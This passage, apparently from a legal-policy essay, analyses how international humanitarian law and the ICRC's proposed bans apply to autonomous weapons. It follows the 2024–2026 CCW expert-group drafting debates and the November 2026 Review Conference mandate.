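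Lawyers disagree about the clause's legal force, partly because its grammar is ambiguous. It may mean that humanity and public conscience are sources of law in their own right, alongside custom, or only that they help to explain where custom comes from. On the second reading, a lawyer who wants to condemn a weapon still has to find a customary rule against it. Britain argued for this narrower reading before the International Court of Justice in the nuclear weapons case. Russia argued that the clause had become redundant once states had written a complete code of the laws of war in 1949 and 1977. The Court disagreed with Russia and called the clause "an effective means" of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, but used it only to confirm that humanitarian law applies to nuclear weapons, and did not derive a ban from it. Judge Shahabuddeen, in his dissent, thought that considerations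 of humanity could have legal force of their own where treaties are silent.

If public conscience is a source of law, someone has to determine what it dictates. Amoroso counts 127 states, along with the Holy See and Palestine, in favour of a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, and 12 states openly against. This large majority, which does not include the United States, Russia or India, supports having some treaty, but that does not establish that the public conscience condemns any particular weapon. The ICRC avoids most of this difficulty by treating the clause as a link between ethics and law, and ethics as a reason for states to adopt new prohibitions. That argument holds on either reading of the clause.

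### The ICRC's proposals

The ICRC first raised concerns about autonomous weapons in 2011 and began asking for agreed limits in 2015. Until 2021 it left open whether those limits should be binding. That May, the ICRC came out for a treaty with three parts:

- a ban on unpredictable systems, meaning those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain;
- a ban on systems that people design or use to apply force against persons;
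- restrictions on all other systems, covering the types of target, the length, area and scale of use, the presence of civilians, and human supervision.

The 2024 submission put this into something close to treaty language. Under its ban on unpredictable systems, a user would have to understand, predict and explain how the weapon will function, in particular what will trigger it, and be able to predict and limit its effects. The ICRC asks for a "reasonable degree of certainty", not perfect foresight. It is less clear how much machine learning the ban would allow. The ICRC lists weapons that incorporate machine learning among those likely to be unpredictable. Even if a system stops learning before it enters service, its users may be unable to explain why it picks the targets it does, so the ban could cover a large share of the systems that recognise targets from images if "explain" is read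 strictly.

The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people borrows from the anti-personnel mine treaty. It would cover any autonomous weapon triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, and any weapon with a target profile that represents people. It would not protect the crew inside a tank, because the tank is the target. The legal reasons explain this distinction better than the objection that machines should not decide who dies, which would apply to the crew too. A soldier can become a protected person in seconds by surrendering or being badly wounded, while a tank remains a military object from one hour to the next.

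The same concern about change explains the restriction of targets to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks. This restriction would rule out autonomous attacks on objects that become lawful targets only through their location, purpose or use, such as a hotel while troops are staying in it or a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross.

By August 2026 the ICRC wanted two paragraphs added to the draft CCW text. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed one banning autonomous weapons that target people and another limiting all others to targets that are military objectives by nature. Its reasons included the risk that armed groups, criminals and police forces might acquire weapons built to target people. Human rights law generally permits police to use force only as a last resort.

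### A worked case

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles until its sensors find a match for a target profile, then dives into the target. Israel's Harpy NG already searches for radio emissions this way for several hours. Suppose a commander launches a hypothetical loitering munition at nine in the morning to search a specified area of farmland, with a village at one edge, until three in the afternoon. It carries one warhead, and its target profiles cover tanks, a model of bus that the enemy has been using to move troops, and groups of people carrying rifles. The commander cannot know which of these it will find first.

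A tank that is a lawful target at launch will almost certainly still be one hours later, so distinction is manageable if the sensors recognise tanks reliably. Proportionality is harder, because the tank may be in an empty field or next to a village school when the munition detects it. Existing law requires the commander to account for this before launch, perhaps by excluding the village from the search area, and, if feasible, to keep the ability to call off the attack.

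The ICRC's proposals would also allow the strike, with conditions on time, area and supervision. The weapon's single warhead already limits the number of strikes. The ICRC's 2021 and 2025 papers would confine such weapons to places without civilians, which might rule out the farmland as well as the village. Its 2024 draft required users to avoid "concentrations" of civilians, which might still allow use over the farmland. None of these texts sets a maximum number of hours, so under both the existing and the proposed rules somebody would still have to judge whether six hours is too long.

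While the bus carries soldiers, its use makes it a military objective. If the soldiers get off at ten and the driver picks up villagers, the bus becomes a civilian object and attacking it is unlawful. The munition might also hit a bus that never carried a soldier, because the target profile covers every bus of that model. Under existing rules, the commander may not launch a six-hour search for buses unless she has good reason to expect that none of them will be carrying civilians. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon that civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger.

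The commander could still have someone follow the bus with a remotely piloted drone and strike while the soldiers are aboard, if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. She could perhaps also use the autonomous munition for ten minutes over a closed military road. The ICRC's restriction to military objectives by nature would forbid the second option but not the first.

Soldiers are lawful targets even when they are asleep or eating, and no existing rule prohibits the use of autonomous weapons in general against them. But the judgement the commander makes at nine must still be correct for whoever the munition finds at two. By then some of the soldiers may be wounded or trying to surrender, and a farmer with a hunting rifle may match the target profile. Amoroso thinks machines might be able to recognise clear signals of surrender, such as raised hands, and cites reports that South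 Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun can do so. That gun operates in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, where there is little to cause errors.

A six-hour search for armed people near a village looks unlawful under existing rules, but a ten-minute search over an isolated trench from which enemy soldiers are firing might well be lawful. The ICRC's proposed ban would forbid both, and would apply to swarms as well. The ICRC argues that using many such weapons without the ability to recognise surrender or wounds may also breach the old rule against fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

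### Lawful attacks that a ban would exclude

The trench example best supports critics of the ICRC's proposals. Remotely piloted drones depend on a radio link that an enemy can jam. If a ban meant to protect people also stops the commander from using an autonomous munition, she may turn to artillery, which could kill more civilians than the munition would if there is a farmhouse nearby.

The ICRC rejects the general claim that autonomous weapons are more precise. It argues that their users know less about the eventual target, and that armies can put better sensors and guidance into weapons that a person aims. It also objects to comparing machines with humans, and would instead compare humans using weapons against targets they choose with humans using weapons against targets they do not specifically choose. This correction is useful because a person is responsible for the attack either way.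 But it assumes that the commander has a precise weapon she can aim, and jamming may leave her without one. The ICRC also fails to distinguish accuracy in hitting a target from specificity in choosing it. An autonomous munition may hit its target very accurately even though nobody chose that particular target.

The better reply is to accept that the ban would forbid some lawful attacks. The ICRC notes that states have often weighed a weapon's military use against its risks and restricted it, even though the general rules did not forbid it in every case. An army could lawfully lay anti-personnel mines in a fenced and guarded field, but most states still banned them because armies so often laid them elsewhere. A simple prohibition is also easier to follow under fire than a rule that requires assessing everything that might happen in the next six hours. Outsiders can also tell more easily when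 someone has broken it, at least if they can establish how the weapon was working.

States can also reverse that choice, as some have with mines. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave the mine ban treaty, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined it. States would face the same pressure to leave a ban on autonomous weapons that target people if one side in a war kept using them. Armies would probably give up less under the restriction to military objectives by nature, because existing law already leaves so few safe ways to use an autonomous weapon against a bus.

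## Where the two views part in the Geneva talks

In 2023 the CCW parties mandated their Group of Governmental Experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). Because the mandate left the instrument's nature open, governments that wanted a treaty could work on the same text as governments that wanted a restatement of existing law. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired thirty days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 and kept a running draft, called the rolling text. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists a draft final report of 7 July 2026 and a revised one of 3 September. The Group adopted the final version by consensus on the evening of 4 September.

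The United Nations (2026) publishes unofficial transcripts of the formal sessions, generated by speech-recognition software, so they may not match delegates' exact words. The chair moved most of the disputed paragraphs into informal talks, so the transcripts are a better record of what each state wanted than of which states conceded.

### The sentence nobody disputed

The eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons that the CCW parties adopted in 2019 do not include the "not unlimited" sentence. By 18 December 2025, the sentence was the first paragraph in the second part of the Group's rolling text. Its wording comes from the CCW's preamble, which has "the parties to an armed conflict" where Article 35(1) has "the Parties to the conflict". This helps to explain why the sentence was uncontroversial. The United States, India, Israel and Türkiye are not parties to Additional Protocol I,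 but they accepted the preamble's wording when they joined the CCW.

On 3 September 2026 the chair began a paragraph-by-paragraph reading at paragraph 26. Nobody asked to speak, so he took this as general agreement and moved on. Paragraph 26 was almost certainly the "not unlimited" sentence, because paragraph 27 of that draft matches the second paragraph of the same part of the December text. The sentence very probably has the same number in the final report, because the definition of autonomous weapons is still paragraph 25 there.

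The silence is weak evidence for either view. Governments can treat Article 35(1) as a general introduction to rules they already accept if they think existing law is enough, or as the reason for writing a treaty if they want one.

Delegates argued about how to word the prohibitions that follow from Article 35(1). Paragraph 31 of the draft began "It is prohibited in all circumstances to use" autonomous weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, cause unnecessary suffering or are otherwise incapable of lawful use. Russia preferred "must not be used" and called this a matter of style. Norway agreed that the two versions meant roughly the same thing, but wanted to keep the word "prohibited" because many states favour a two-tier instrument, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Switzerland, Cuba, Austria, Panama and Peru supported Norway. Russia seems to have won, because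 Türkiye listed paragraph 31 the next day among those that use "must", according to the United Nations transcript.

### Which weapons the text covers

Paragraph 25 covers any set of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without an operator intervening. The lawyer Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), notes that earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". In Sari's example, a military weather station was not part of a missile battery under the old wording, because the battery may use the station's data but can fire without them. Under the new wording, a sensor in a network might count as part of a weapon merely because it can feed data to one, and a state might then have to review the sensor under Article 36. The chair told delegates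 that the new wording meant the same as the old. Sari doubts this, with some reason, since many parts can operate together without being designed to.

Before the Group adopted the paragraph, the chair put several understandings on record. The definition depends on what a system can do, and the Group had declined to base it on the system's purpose. Phalanx therefore probably falls within it, since the gun could kill a pilot even though crews use it mainly against missiles. The chair also distinguished a class of targets from a specific group that the attack's planners have chosen. A drone sent to look for tanks would be an autonomous weapon under this definition, but a drone sent against one tank column that the commander has identified apparently would not.

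### Whether the law depends on the technology

In the December text, the paragraph applying IHL to all weapons ended with "applicable regardless of the technology used". The September draft left out these words, and Russia asked for them back. The United States raised a legal concern that some rules depend on the technology. The CCW's protocols, for example, set different rules for mines, booby traps and incendiary weapons. The United States proposed saying instead that IHL "includes rules that are applicable regardless of the technology used to conduct the attack". Its example was Article 59 of Additional Protocol I, which forbids attacks on undefended towns "by any means whatsoever".

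Russia replied that it read the original words to mean only that IHL applies to every weapon, and that how a particular rule applies could still depend on the technology. The chair put the Russian wording in brackets and left the two delegations to discuss it informally.

Both governments are right about the law. IHL applies to all weapons, and some of its rules address particular weapons. A sentence stating both points would settle the disagreement without requiring either side to change its position.

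Russia's broad wording supports the argument against new limits, which is that the law already deals with weapons that use artificial intelligence. The American objection is correct, but it weakens that argument. States wrote special rules for mines and incendiary weapons on top of the general law, so they can do the same for autonomous weapons. A supporter of a treaty could quote the American explanation in favour of one.

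### Making, storing and transferring the weapons

Under the December text, states were to "refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" autonomous weapons that they could not use in compliance with IHL, though they could keep a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures. This provision was paragraph 34 of the July draft, and the chair deleted it on 3 September. New Zealand, Germany, Ireland and the Philippines regretted the deletion, and Cuba, Chile and Sri Lanka raised concerns, but none of them blocked the text because of it. Germany said for the record that it still considered these issues an integral part of future negotiations, and Ireland accepted the deletion on the understanding that states could reintroduce the paragraph later.

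Some of the doubts came from states that otherwise favored the text. In an earlier session transcribed by the United Nations (2026), Ukraine asked whether the paragraph was meant to work like the "never under any circumstances" clauses in treaties on weapons of mass destruction. Ukraine thought that if so, the paragraph should use the same words, and that if not, the Group was creating another standard whose limits nobody had worked out. Australia could accept the paragraph provided a later negotiation settled how it would operate, including the exceptions for countermeasures.

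The view that existing law is enough is weakest on this point. Article 35(1) limits what parties to a conflict may choose, and most of IHL governs how they use weapons once fighting has started. Article 36 requires a state to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful, but does not expressly forbid the state to build it. The deleted paragraph would therefore have added to existing law, which probably made it hard to keep in a text that also had to satisfy governments that wanted only to restate that law.

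A representative of Nottingham University argued that if the text prohibits using certain weapons, it should at least prohibit states from making them. That is logical, but the paragraph would have covered only weapons with no lawful use at all. Since the same drone may be unlawful over a town and lawful over a desert, it would be hard to say which drones in a warehouse a state had to destroy. A ban on transfers alone might be easier to agree on. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers prohibits their use and transfer but does not mention manufacture.

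The same dispute arose in milder form over weapons reviews. Türkiye objected that the draft took the phrase "study, development, acquisition or adoption" from Article 36, part of a treaty it has not joined. But one of the 2019 guiding principles, which Türkiye had accepted, contained that phrase, with the qualification that reviews are "in accordance with States' obligations". Ukraine added that some states outside the Protocol review their weapons effectively, while some inside it have no review procedure. The United States wanted to delete "must" from the paragraph on reviews, and both it and Russia opposed a clause requiring states to review modified weapons. The paragraph remained in the last day's text, and Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations.

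### What human judgement and control requires

The December text stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that autonomous weapons comply with international law. It then listed measures that states "should" take. A human should assess the legal obligations, and the people responsible should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The system should not be able to significantly change its mission without human intervention, and someone should be able to deactivate it in time.

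Few governments objected to the general idea of human control. At a preparatory meeting the week after the Group finished, even Russia called it an important element in complying with IHL. But Russia added that states should decide the specific forms of control for themselves, which would allow them to choose almost any level of control.

The September draft added the words "as feasible" to a paragraph on the factors that people should consider when exercising judgement. Sri Lanka objected that this "transforms an imperative legal duty into a discretionary operational preference". An army might argue, for example, that monitoring its weapons was not feasible during intense fighting. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, worried that the revised text could make the whole list of measures look optional.

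Sri Lanka's concern is reasonable, but the law of armed conflict already uses the word "feasible". Article 57 applies it to precautions in attack, and the CCW's rules on mines define it as "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, taking humanitarian as well as military considerations into account. A commander with ten seconds to decide cannot consider everything, so the word can reasonably limit how much she must consider. The danger is that it could also be read as limiting whether she has to exercise judgement at all. A text could prevent this by stating the duty to exercise human judgement without a qualifier and applying "feasible" only to particular measures.

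The same word had also appeared in two paragraphs on bias. Norway pointed out that these paragraphs said only what states "should" do, so they did not require the impossible. Britain and Switzerland thought the word weakened the paragraphs, the United States said it did not need a qualifier there, and the chair declared the phrase "out of the window".

Delegations also disagreed about how well people must understand the weapon. The chair had already dropped "explainable" from the draft, to the regret of Pakistan, Chile and several others, but had kept "reliable", "predictable" and "traceable". The United States and Israel wanted to delete the subparagraph. Türkiye called absolute predictability unrealistic for learning systems and asked for a qualifier such as "reasonably". Pakistan wanted to keep predictability, but agreed with Türkiye that absolute predictability was out of reach and was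 open to a qualifier. Switzerland wanted to keep the wording unchanged and asked how anyone could comply with IHL, for instance when estimating collateral damage, without being able to predict a system's effects.

The United States also wanted the text to link the measures on testing, training and bias clearly to compliance with IHL. Ireland and Pakistan were open to this. Switzerland was willing to consider such language but thought that states should also be able to go "beyond IHL" where a measure had other uses. This is probably the clearest statement in the September debate of how the two views differ. A list of measures that exist only to help states comply with present law is a guide to that law, but states are adding to the law if a measure can have another purpose, such as respecting human dignity.

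On the last day, Türkiye stated that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and do not require constant direct control of a weapon. The statement is one state's reading of the text and does not bind the others, but because the text was adopted by consensus, the statement makes it harder to argue later that every state accepted a new duty. Presenting the report a few days later, the chair nevertheless called control and human judgement a "requirement". Both descriptions can be true if the requirement already follows from existing law.

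States have not settled how much control is required. The December text listed the right variables, such as duration and area, but gave no values for them, and a single time limit would not suit both a ship at sea and a drone over farmland. States could instead tie the permitted time to how long the commander's information about civilians in the area stays reliable. That would give them a limit they could check after an attack, and the two sides might find they disagree about fewer cases than they expected.

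### Weapons that target people

The December text did not ban autonomous weapons that target people. It did prohibit making civilians the object of attack, but existing law already does that. It also recommended that states "restrict their use to military objects". Read literally, that would rule out using the weapons against soldiers, who are not objects. But the stated purpose was to reduce harm to civilians, so the recommendation would be a weak basis for protecting combatants.

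The ICRC (2026) had asked for such a ban in August, and Stop Killer Robots repeated the call on 3 September. It is a little odd that the Group's definition depends on loss of life while its prohibitions do not single out weapons designed to kill people.

A complete ban, unlike the duty to exercise human judgement, is difficult to present as part of existing law because soldiers are generally lawful targets. Governments that wanted only to restate existing law therefore had no legal reason to accept a ban. Realistic tests could narrow the dispute. The case for a ban would be much stronger if they showed that sensors could not reliably recognise surrender or wounds, and weaker if sensors did so reliably in a wide range of conditions. No test could answer the objection that a machine should not select a person to kill, so states would have to settle that part by deciding what they are willing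 to give up.

### The November 2026 mandate

Support for negotiating had grown quickly by then. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The women's peace organisation WILPF reported that the number passed 70 during the March 2026 session, when a group of African states joined. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among the supporters, just over half of the convention's 128.

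In October 2026 a resolution on autonomous weapons reportedly received 163 votes in favour in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. That is far more than the number of states ready to negotiate, but voting for a non-binding resolution commits a government to less. The Assembly also decides by majority, so no single state can block a resolution there.

The Group recommended that the CCW's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November, endorse the set of elements and decide by consensus how to continue the work. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the text did not fully reflect the Group's progress but was enough to start negotiations. At the September preparatory meeting, Austria argued that another mandate merely to deliberate would solve nothing, while Russia repeated its opposition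 to new restrictions and said the Group should remain a forum for discussions.

By the middle of the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push to negotiate a treaty within a year. The attempt failed just before five in the morning on 21 November, when negotiators could not overcome Russian objections in an all-night session, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Before the conference, the same site had reported that the United States was also seeking to block binding rules. Türkiye had said in September that the Group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

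The conference instead gave the Group a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) that the drafting will continue until 2028 and that the Group is to recommend whether the result should be legally binding. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, calls the outcome a minimal consensus, which seems fair. Elaborating an instrument goes further than formulating elements of one, so supporters of a treaty can now ask for complete articles, but states that refused a binding treaty in 2026 can still do so in 2028.

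Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Neither Russia nor the United States joined those treaties, and one on autonomous weapons might well start without them too. Russia maintains that discussing the subject in another forum would be counterproductive. Keeping the talks in the CCW benefits a government that wants no new restrictions, because it has a veto there.
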